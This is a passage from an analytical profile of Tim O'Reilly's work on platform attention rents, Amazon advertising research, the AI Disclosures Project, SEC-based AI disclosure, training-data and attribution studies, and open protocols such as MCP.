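By then O'Reilly had spent several years on the narrower question of how platforms profit from the way they rank things. In 2018 he reviewed *The Value of Everything* by the economist Mariana Mazzucato, and by 2020 he was leading a research project with her at University College London (UCL), where Strauss also worked.

Someone who controls something scarce can collect economic rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay. In *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (2024), O'Reilly accepted that some rents are useful, such as the high profits an innovator earns until others catch up. He objected to the rents that a dominant company extracts once its market stops growing.

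Attention is the scarce resource on the internet. Google and Amazon grew by sorting through more pages and products than anyone could examine, and users learned to trust whatever came first. That trust is valuable because the company can then put something else first. An algorithmic attention rent is the extra profit a platform makes by steering users' attention to what pays it instead of what serves them best. On Amazon, shoppers see worse results, and merchants must pay for a position their products used to earn on merit, then pass some of the cost on in higher prices.

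O'Reilly thought platforms changed when they ran out of new users. The share of American adults using the internet rose from about 60 percent in 2000 to nearly 80 percent in 2011 and 83 percent in 2013, but did not rise in 2014. Investors still expected growth, so the companies had to earn more from their existing users. O'Reilly's view had changed greatly since 2005, when he praised Google's advertisements as friendly to consumers.

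O'Reilly overstated the share of advertisements in Amazon's search results when he wrote that a typical page has 16 advertisements and only four organic (unpaid) results. The research firm he quoted was describing the first twenty products a shopper sees. Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, counted about 12 paid positions among the 60 on a standard desktop page, excluding special panels such as "editorial picks". Advertisements do usually fill the first four positions, which matter most.

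### The Amazon search study

Rock, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato tested the theory in *Behind the Clicks* (2024), which the Social Science Research Council, a research organisation in New York, lists with the group's other work. They analysed more than 2,000 Amazon searches and the three products that shoppers clicked most in each. They then estimated how far a product's price, its quality and its place on the screen explained the clicks. Their main findings were:

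- among the most-clicked products, advertisements cost 17 percent more on average than organic results and ranked about a third lower by Amazon's own measure of relevance;
- both relevance and a prominent position strongly predicted clicks;
- in the five most prominent places, four of which are typically advertisements, shoppers responded less to price and relevance.

The last finding is the most important for the theory, because Amazon would gain little by putting worse products first if shoppers skipped them. But Amazon doesn't assign positions at random, so an unmeasured factor, such as a well-known brand, could explain some of the clicks. The study also measures clicks, not purchases.

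Other researchers found a similar difference in price. Yu followed several thousand search terms for two months in 2022, covering over a million searches, and found that the top advertised products cost 16 percent more than comparable organic ones. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) gives an example in which four advertised products averaged $25.80 and the top four organic ones $18.83, a gap of 37 percent, but that is a single search. The evidence on shoppers' behavior is more mixed. *Online consumers shy away from sponsored product listings, study finds* (2023) reported research by Mingyu Joo and colleagues finding that shoppers avoid sponsored listings, which seems to contradict the view that they click whatever comes first. Both could be right if people avoid advertisements in general but still click those at the very top.

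A more basic objection is that advertising can give shoppers useful information. Amazon's ranking depends partly on past sales and reviews, so a good new product may start near the bottom, and paying for a better position lets shoppers find it. Yu found that advertising made less established products more visible. The disadvantage new products face in the organic ranking also weakens the comparison in *Behind the Clicks*, which treats that ranking as the standard of quality.

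Yu then estimated what would happen if Amazon replaced all its advertisements with organic results. If its commission on sales stayed the same, shoppers would be 12.6 percent better off and sellers' profits would rise by 14.1 percent. But Amazon would probably raise the commission in response, by 4.7 percentage points in the model, leaving shoppers 4.3 percent worse off than now and sellers' profits 8.4 percent lower. Yu also found that both groups would do best with fewer advertisements than Amazon currently shows, and suggested that a cap might be better than a ban.

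O'Reilly and his colleagues answered the claim that advertising informs shoppers. In slides from May 2024, *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, Strauss argued that economists' usual view of advertising comes from markets where information is scarce. Amazon's shoppers have too much information and rely on the ranking to sort it, so an advertisement that pushes down a better result leaves them worse informed. In *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) made a related argument against the antitrust doctrine that "competition is just a click away". The doctrine depends on shoppers noticing worse results and leaving, but people who trust the ranking may keep clicking.

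The disagreement is mainly about how well shoppers judge products. Yu's model assumes they judge accurately, which Yu lists as a caveat, while O'Reilly's group thinks they often settle for whatever is near the top. The evidence so far, including Yu's figures, supports the group's view that Amazon shows too many advertisements. But if Amazon can recover the lost money through commissions, its power comes from merchants' dependence as well as its control of attention, and rules about rankings alone would not remove that power.

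### What annual reports leave out

Outsiders struggle to measure attention rents because the companies publish so little. Listed American companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Regulating Big Tech* (Mazzucato, Strauss and colleagues, 2023), which O'Reilly co-wrote, found that the 10-Ks of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft disclose little about the companies' free services, how many people use them or how they make money. O'Reilly and his co-authors blamed rules designed for industrial companies with physical assets. A free service has no sales of its own to report, even when it supplies the attention that advertisers pay for.

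Mazzucato and Strauss wanted the SEC to require companies to disclose operating metrics, the figures a company uses internally to steer a product. In *Big Tech must stop hiding*, published in Gulf Times, they also proposed that companies publish detailed accounts for any product with at least $5 billion in annual revenue, which would include Apple's AirPods. They said this would be no burden because the companies already have the user data. Disclosure would add no cost for collecting that data, but it would let rivals see the figures.

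### The AI Disclosures Project

O'Reilly and Strauss took this approach to AI in July 2024, when the Social Science Research Council launched the AI Disclosures Project under their leadership. Its purpose was to develop good practice for what companies disclose about their AI models. The Omidyar Network, which had also supported the work at UCL, funded the project with the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

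The case for AI disclosure rested on the claim in the title of O'Reilly's 2023 essay, that one cannot regulate what one does not understand. This makes sense for small changes to a ranking or a chatbot's answers that no single user would notice. It is too strong as a general rule, because governments can ban a plainly harmful practice without seeing a company's internal figures.

O'Reilly also thought regulators should record what good service looked like while AI companies were still trying to please their users, before the incentives changed. He asked whether these companies would be immune to the pressures that had turned earlier ones against their users, and answered, "I think not." This was a forecast, and the theory of attention rents focuses on advertising, whereas AI companies in 2024 earned most of their money from subscriptions and usage fees. A customer who pays directly has a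 clearer reason to leave when quality falls.

### What AI researchers study

In April 2025, the project published a test of whether OpenAI's models recognised O'Reilly's books and a study of whether commercial incentives were already shaping safety research. For the study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used OpenAI's language models to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received credit in proportion to its share of the paper's authors.

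The companies' most cited safety work was on alignment and testing models, mostly before release. To see who studied the risks of products already in use, the researchers searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for keywords. About 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers matched. The table shows the counts and their shares of the 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

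| Area | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

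None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to teenagers. Strauss and colleagues concluded that companies "severely neglect" such risks because research on them could hurt sales or help people who sue.

The table supports only part of this explanation. Companies published relatively little on medicine and misinformation, but relative to their output, they published twice as much as universities on accuracy and about as much on persuasion and disclosure. Universities have no chatbot to protect, so something else must explain why they neglected these subjects too. A likely reason, which the paper discusses at length, is lack of data, since only the companies can see how people use their products. Keyword searches also miss papers that use other words, and counts of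 published papers leave out companies' private research.

The paper proposes that companies give outsiders access to records of how their systems behave in use. This remedy is better suited to the lack of data than to the accusation. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. To encourage companies to take part, the proposal would give them legal protection similar to what American law gives banks that report suspicious transactions.

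### Using securities law

By October 2025 O'Reilly and Strauss had a more specific plan, set out in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), to add AI to the reports that listed companies already file. They based it on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires a company to report a material cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how it manages such risks. Information is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. For an uncertain event, this means weighing both its probability and its size.

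Under the plan, the SEC would first publish guidance, with examples, on which AI events are material. A new item on the 8-K would then cover AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans, a major outage, errors that a company must correct for many customers, or the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. Companies would have to report a change to a model only if it had a meaningful effect on the business. The annual 10-K would gain a section on where the company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests it and which suppliers it depends on. The SEC would also prosecute companies that make false claims about AI.

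To show the need for disclosure, the team collected 7,856 8-K filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025. A language model judged two-thirds of those it could classify to be positive in tone, and safety rarely came up. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies use many 8-Ks to announce agreements and financial results, which they present as good news. The team makes a stronger case about large companies. Amazon made only 14 filings and Microsoft 10, so a compulsory annual section would add a lot.

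The plan's most obvious limit was that OpenAI and Anthropic, then private companies, didn't have to file these reports. The JOBS Act of 2012 had raised the threshold for reporting from 500 shareholders to either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income. Employees who receive stock as pay don't count, and an investment vehicle with many members counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues wanted Congress and the SEC to count the investors behind such vehicles, narrow the exemption for employees, and require companies to report once they had raised, for example, $1 billion privately. The brief also discusses an effort to make financial reporting less frequent and notes that O'Reilly had invested in the stock exchange that proposed it.

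A deeper problem is that the plan relies on investors to restrain companies. In *WTF?* O'Reilly had blamed the pursuit of shareholder value for much of the harm that companies do. If a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking for hours raises the share price, as it may, investors have no reason to object until lawsuits begin. The brief suggests that unusual changes in engagement or harmful answers should prompt a company to consider filing a report. But the company would still ask whether the change mattered to investors, who profit from attention rents.

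Strauss and O'Reilly were also dismissive of other dangers. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025), they contrasted the story of a runaway superintelligence with that of a commercial technology under pressure to make money, and wrote that only the second belonged in corporate filings. They preferred their approach to rules based on what a model can do, although O'Reilly had himself called for registering models above a certain level of power in 2023.

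There is a good case for keeping such rules. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon may not affect its developer's business until after a disaster, and most of the victims would not be shareholders. In The Regulatory Review's *Risk Identification in AI Regulation*, the law professor Daniel Ho pointed to cybersecurity and dangerous pathogens, where the government already requires reports of emerging risks and investigates them. Ho wasn't replying to O'Reilly, but such reports would go to officials who can act on a danger before it costs anyone money. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, likewise treats outside regulation of AI companies as a separate task from their internal governance. Strauss and O'Reilly conceded that "no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk", but didn't say which other rules they would accept.

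## Training data and open protocols for AI, 2024–2026

O'Reilly's June 2024 article "How to Fix 'AI's Original Sin'" addressed another complaint about AI companies, that they had built their models from other people's work without paying for it. He had a financial stake in the issue as a publisher.

### Paying authors

In a passage reprinted in Conffab's *How to Fix "AI's Original Sin"* (2024), O'Reilly wrote that the fine points of copyright mattered less than the question "Who will get what, and why?" He wanted everyone who helps produce an AI service to share in its value in proportion to their contribution.

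He summarised two precedents in a July newsletter, which a blogger reposted as *Building more sustainable AI ecosystem* (2024). Search engines copied websites to build their indexes, but they sent visitors back. When music companies wanted YouTube to remove videos containing their songs, it offered to run advertisements on the videos and share the revenue. O'Reilly thought AI companies needed a similar bargain for their own sake. Executives had told him they feared a "data wall", the point at which they would have used up the public internet and the remaining data would be behind paywalls or tied up in exclusive deals.

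The YouTube precedent is less encouraging than O'Reilly suggests. Content ID, YouTube's system for paying music companies, works because software can match a song in a video to a recording on file, but a language model's answer may draw slightly on thousands of texts. The music companies could also threaten legal action. In *Reclaiming our Freedom in the AI Era*, O'Reilly (2026) himself describes Content ID as YouTube's response to takedown notices and lawsuits. Authors who can't make a comparable threat have little to bargain with, so the copyright questions he set aside matter a great deal to who gets paid and how much.

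According to the AI Disclosures Project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Future Human+AI Economy* (2026), O'Reilly's own company worked with the start-up Miso.ai on O'Reilly Answers, which finds relevant passages, cites them and calculates royalties for their authors. Payment is easier here than for training data because the software records which passages it fetches, while nobody has an equivalent record of what a model learned from each book during training.

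### Did OpenAI train on O'Reilly's books?

Authors also need to know whether a company used their work. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether three OpenAI models recognised 34 books from O'Reilly Media. The publisher gives away the first 1,500 characters of every chapter and all of chapters one and four, and charges for the rest. OpenAI had no licence for any of the books.

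The researchers used a membership inference test, which estimates from a model's answers whether a text was in its training data. They cut the books into 13,962 passages of roughly 120 words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, paraphrase each passage three times. Then they asked the OpenAI model to pick the original from the four versions. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers repeated the question with the options in all 24 orders. A passage's score is the share of the 24 answers that were correct.

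GPT-4o picked the original text 78 percent of the time even in books published after its training data ended, because capable models are good at telling human prose from a machine's paraphrase. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained on a book. A higher score on older books, which the model could have seen in training, would be more useful evidence.

The researchers measured this with AUROC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a measure separates two groups. For GPT-4o, they compared 19 books published before its training data ended in October 2023 with 5 published afterwards, which makes 95 pairs of an older and a newer book. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the older book has the higher score, and chance would give about 0.5. GPT-4o's AUROC on paywalled text was 0.82, so the older book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 pairs.

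| Model | Originals picked in newer books | AUROC, paywalled text (95% interval) | AUROC, free text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 57% | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

The GPT-4o result held in several checks. When the researchers shuffled the "older" and "newer" labels 5,000 times, only 1.4 percent of the shuffles gave a score as high as 0.82. The score stayed between 0.79 and 0.87 when they left out any single book, and paraphrases by two other models produced higher scores than Claude's did. GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ended at the same time, scored near chance, which counts against the explanation that older books are easier to recognise. But Mini is a smaller model and may have memorised less.

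The study's main weakness is that its comparison group had only five newer books, and draft chapters of at least two were released before publication. O'Reilly Media released drafts of *Building Green Software* from July 2023, and nine of the sixteen chapters of *Deciphering Data Architectures* were online by that September. If GPT-4o trained on these drafts, the study understates its recognition. Without *Building Green Software*, the score for free and paywalled text together rises from 0.79 to 0.86.

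The AI Disclosures Project's first public claims were stronger than the evidence. TechCrunch's headline of 1 April 2025, listed in the Social Science Research Council's *Press Coverage*, was "Researchers suggest OpenAI trained AI models on paywalled O'Reilly books". That August, Strauss went further than "suggest" in the project's *Year One*, writing that the research showed "OpenAI increasingly trains its models on non-public copyrighted book material."

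In a version revised in 2026, Rosenblat and colleagues call the finding preliminary and write that recognition "does not, by itself, establish training inclusion". They also play down the gap between paywalled and free text. When they compared neighbouring passages on either side of the paywall, GPT-4o no longer scored higher on the paid text, with 0.80 on the free passages and 0.74 on the paid ones. The word "increasingly" has the least support because it depends on comparing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may differ in size and design as well as in training data.

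No test of this kind can prove that OpenAI trained on the books. To prove it, researchers would need to know how a copy of GPT-4o trained without the books would score, and only OpenAI could build one. The test also can't show how the text reached the model. All the tested books were in LibGen, a pirate library, but passages could also have come from online quotations or from text that users pasted into their questions.

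The authors declare that O'Reilly runs the company that publishes the books and that the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work. He also helped design the study. The authors have released their code and numerical results, so others can check the statistics but not the copyrighted passages.

This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o had been exposed to some of the paywalled text, but weak evidence of how this happened. In *Human-Pilled*, O'Reilly (2026) wrote that AI companies "have more or less pirated our books", but his study doesn't establish that.

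### Websites that AI reads but doesn't cite

AI search tools also read websites when someone asks a question. If the answer doesn't link to a site, the site doesn't get the visitors that search engines traditionally sent in exchange for using its content. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and their colleagues examined about 14,000 conversations from LMArena, a site where people compare AI models. They counted the relevant pages that each system read but did not cite.

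Perplexity's Sonar read about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92 percent of its answers. The researchers estimated that an average answer from either system left about three relevant sites uncited. The gap between what GPT-4o read and what it cited looked tiny, but they attributed this to OpenAI's logs, which contain less information about what the model read. Google's and Perplexity's own apps may display sources differently from LMArena, so the figures may not match what most users see.

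This complaint is easier to act on than the one about training, because the company already has a list of the pages its system read and could publish it. Meanwhile, site owners are blocking AI companies' crawlers. A 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, which Rosenblat and colleagues cite, found that owners had closed off about 5 percent of the text in major training collections in less than a year.

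### Disclosure as a protocol

In March 2025 O'Reilly changed what he meant by disclosure. Legislators in 15 American states had considered at least 40 disclosure measures, most of which would only have required that people be told they were dealing with AI. In the AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think it means* (2025), he compared these measures to food labels, sometimes useful but far too narrow.

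O'Reilly now argued that every networking protocol is a system of disclosures. When a browser requests a web page, it identifies what kind of program it is and lists the languages and formats it accepts. The server replies with a status code and a description of what it is sending. Both receive the information they need to act without filing a report with a regulator. O'Reilly extended the idea to accounting standards and road signs. American towns could use hidden speed limits to collect fines from drivers until laws in the 1940s required them to post a sign wherever the limit changed.

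He also contrasted roads with railways. A railway's owner decides where the trains go and charges for every trip, while anyone can build a house or shop beside a road and connect a driveway. He thought AI sold through a few companies' metered services looked like a railway, and that freely available models joined by common protocols could look more like roads.

The new definition leaves out much of what he originally wanted to know. A protocol requires a system to share only what an exchange needs, which never includes a company's operating metrics. Millions of browsers exchange data with Google every day without receiving an explanation of why one result ranks above another. O'Reilly acknowledged in the same essay that Google, Amazon and Meta had built monopolies or near-monopolies on the internet's open standards. He still preferred these to monopolies bought with investors' money, because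 the three companies had "earned" theirs in the marketplace.

He was also still pursuing conventional disclosure, since the plan to use securities law came seven months later. But in "The Missing Mechanisms of the Agentic Economy", which O'Reilly Media published in March 2026, he wrote that the opportunity to get operating metrics into AI regulation had been "very short". He called the failure productive because it had made him look for other ways to influence the market.

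### The Model Context Protocol and lock-in

O'Reilly was most interested in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside data and tools. Without a common protocol, developers need a separate connector for every pairing of an application and a service, so ten applications and twenty services would need 200 connectors. With MCP, each application and service implements the protocol once, for a total of 30 implementations.

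In *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (2025), Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss argued that open protocols could prevent lock-in. As rival models become equally good, companies compete over context, meaning the conversations, files and project data that make an assistant useful to a particular person. More context gives better answers, which attract more users, who supply more context. A user who switches to another assistant has to build up that context again.

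Their remedy has three parts. MCP would let a new assistant connect to the same calendar, documents and code as the old one. Open interfaces would stop the company that holds the calendar from blocking the connection. Portable memory would let users transfer what the old assistant had stored about them.

AI companies have a large role in running MCP. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation to host MCP and other open projects, with Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as co-founders. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among its top-tier members. In O'Reilly Media's *Why open source matters for AI*, O'Reilly called the arrangement "at least a partial guarantee of its independence". That seems right, because rivals can stop one another from taking over the protocol and outsiders do some of the work. An engineer at the retailer Nordstrom,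 for example, maintains the protocol's main testing tool.

AI companies all gain when their assistants can reach more outside data, so they have good reason to support MCP. But a market leader has little to gain from letting users take their histories elsewhere, although challengers would be happy to import them. MCP has spread without making those histories portable. Almost two years after MCP's release, O'Reilly was still complaining that memory "locks your context inside one provider's walls", in a passage that his former conference partner Battelle (2026) quotes in *Missing Mechanisms*.

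O'Reilly's project is developing an open memory protocol. Battelle recalls his 2018 proposal for a law requiring large companies to let users move their data in machine-readable form. A law like this is probably necessary, because the companies that would have to adopt portable memory are the ones with the most to lose from it.

Common protocols also do little to reduce attention rents. O'Reilly's example is ChatGPT showing a user Booking.com instead of Airbnb. Both companies can connect through MCP, but OpenAI still decides which one the user sees. OpenAI denies that commercial considerations play a part, but O'Reilly finds that hard to believe. He wants AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for users) to choose services by usefulness alone, as Google once ranked its unpaid search results, but he doesn't explain who would enforce this.

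### Missing mechanisms

In 2026, probably in the spring, the AI Disclosures Project moved from the SSRC to Code for Science & Society, a non-profit in Portland. Strauss lists his SSRC post as ending that year, and the SSRC was still listing the project's articles in late February. Code for Science & Society's *AI Disclosures Project* gives the project's aim as "Participatory, decentralized AI markets built for human participation, reward, and oversight." The description no longer mentions disclosure, except in the project's name.

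O'Reilly's new theme was "missing mechanisms", the rules and incentives that decide who gets paid, who gets credit and who can take part. He borrowed the idea from mechanism design, a branch of economics in which economists start with a desired outcome and work backwards to rules that will lead self-interested people to produce it. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, saw that people won't reliably reveal what they know unless it benefits them.

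Much of the March 2026 essay concerns skills, packages of instructions that teach an AI agent to do a particular job. O'Reilly wanted, among other things,

- markets where experts can sell skills;
- bodies to certify them, for example to check that a medical skill follows current guidelines;
- registries and neutral search, so that agents can find the best skill or service;
- a way to pay for each use.

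These goals are reasonable, but they are not yet mechanisms in the economists' sense. Hurwicz's successors specify the rules and work out how people will behave under them, while O'Reilly mostly identifies gaps. He also stretches the term to cover TCP/IP and the web, much as he once stretched "open source" to cover Amazon's reviews. He described the essay as a work in progress and warned against settling on answers too early.

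He and Strauss tried to make further progress at a meeting of twenty experts at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy, from 27 April to 1 May 2026. The economist Nicole Immorlica lectured on mechanism design, and Paul Farrow of Microsoft led a discussion of the company's marketplace for selling publishers' content to AI answer engines. Alex Hancock of Block demonstrated an agent that reached web content through MCP, with attribution and payment built in. Mark Nottingham, who had helped draft a standard under which AI crawlers would pay publishers for access, also attended.

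These schemes were more concrete than anything in O'Reilly's essay. But four of the twenty participants worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. None of those named came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which would have to adopt and pay for most of the schemes, and no authors' organisation was present.

In "AI Sovereignty and the Architecture of Participation", published in June, O'Reilly identified a serious limit to his approach. Countries that want control over their AI can download free models and use open protocols, but running the models at scale takes chips, electricity and data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. "Open weights running on three companies' servers is not sovereignty," he wrote. He proposed public investment in infrastructure, including systems that share work between large data centres and users' own machines. This proposal gives government a much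 larger role than his case for protocols did.

### What O'Reilly sells

*Human-Pilled*, which O'Reilly published in October 2026, begins with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with enough computing power beat methods built on human expertise. O'Reilly accepts this but argues that expertise still gives a model focus.

Tim O'Reilly's main example comes from his own company. Andrew Odewahn, its chief technology officer, had an AI assistant that agreed with a manager's request to hire another person. Odewahn then had it consult O'Reilly Expert Intelligence, an MCP server that lets a model answer from the company's books. This time the assistant drew on a Google book about keeping large systems running and advised against the hire, on the grounds that the team was losing time to repetitive manual work and another person would make this worse.

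O'Reilly concedes that the model already contained much of this knowledge, so naming the book in the question might have produced the same advice without the product. He doesn't report whether the advice was good.

Expert Intelligence is part of a business that would gain from most of the missing mechanisms, including a skills market, a payment system and search that treats subscription sites fairly. O'Reilly Media sells content for use by AI systems and is working out how to sell skills written with its authors. O'Reilly is open about this commercial interest, and he was right about Microsoft's code in 1996, when he also had a product to protect. But his evidence that experts need such markets comes mainly from a company that hopes to sell in them.

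The same essay contains his strongest reply to the objection that AI companies have less reason than Google to turn against their users because they earn most of their revenue from subscriptions and fees. In a passage that the blog (Roughly) Daily reprinted, he argued that the companies have raised so much money that repaying it must come before everything else. He wrote that in some ways AI was "enshittified from the beginning", using the writer Cory Doctorow's word for services that get worse as their owners extract more from them. This pressure exists whether or not a chatbot carries advertisements, but the companies could also earn the money by selling better products.

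In *What Happened to Silicon Valley?*, a lecture published that November, O'Reilly (2026) blamed shareholder capitalism, monopoly ambitions and hype for the industry's turn from serving customers to extracting money from them. He was more hopeful on 2 December at an open-source conference at George Mason University. According to Tamari's (2026) notes, *Tim O'Reilly keynote*, he said that people working "for the love of it" eventually escape every attempt to enclose a technology. He had been less hopeful in June, when he wrote that the web broke Microsoft's hold on software and then produced new gatekeepers.
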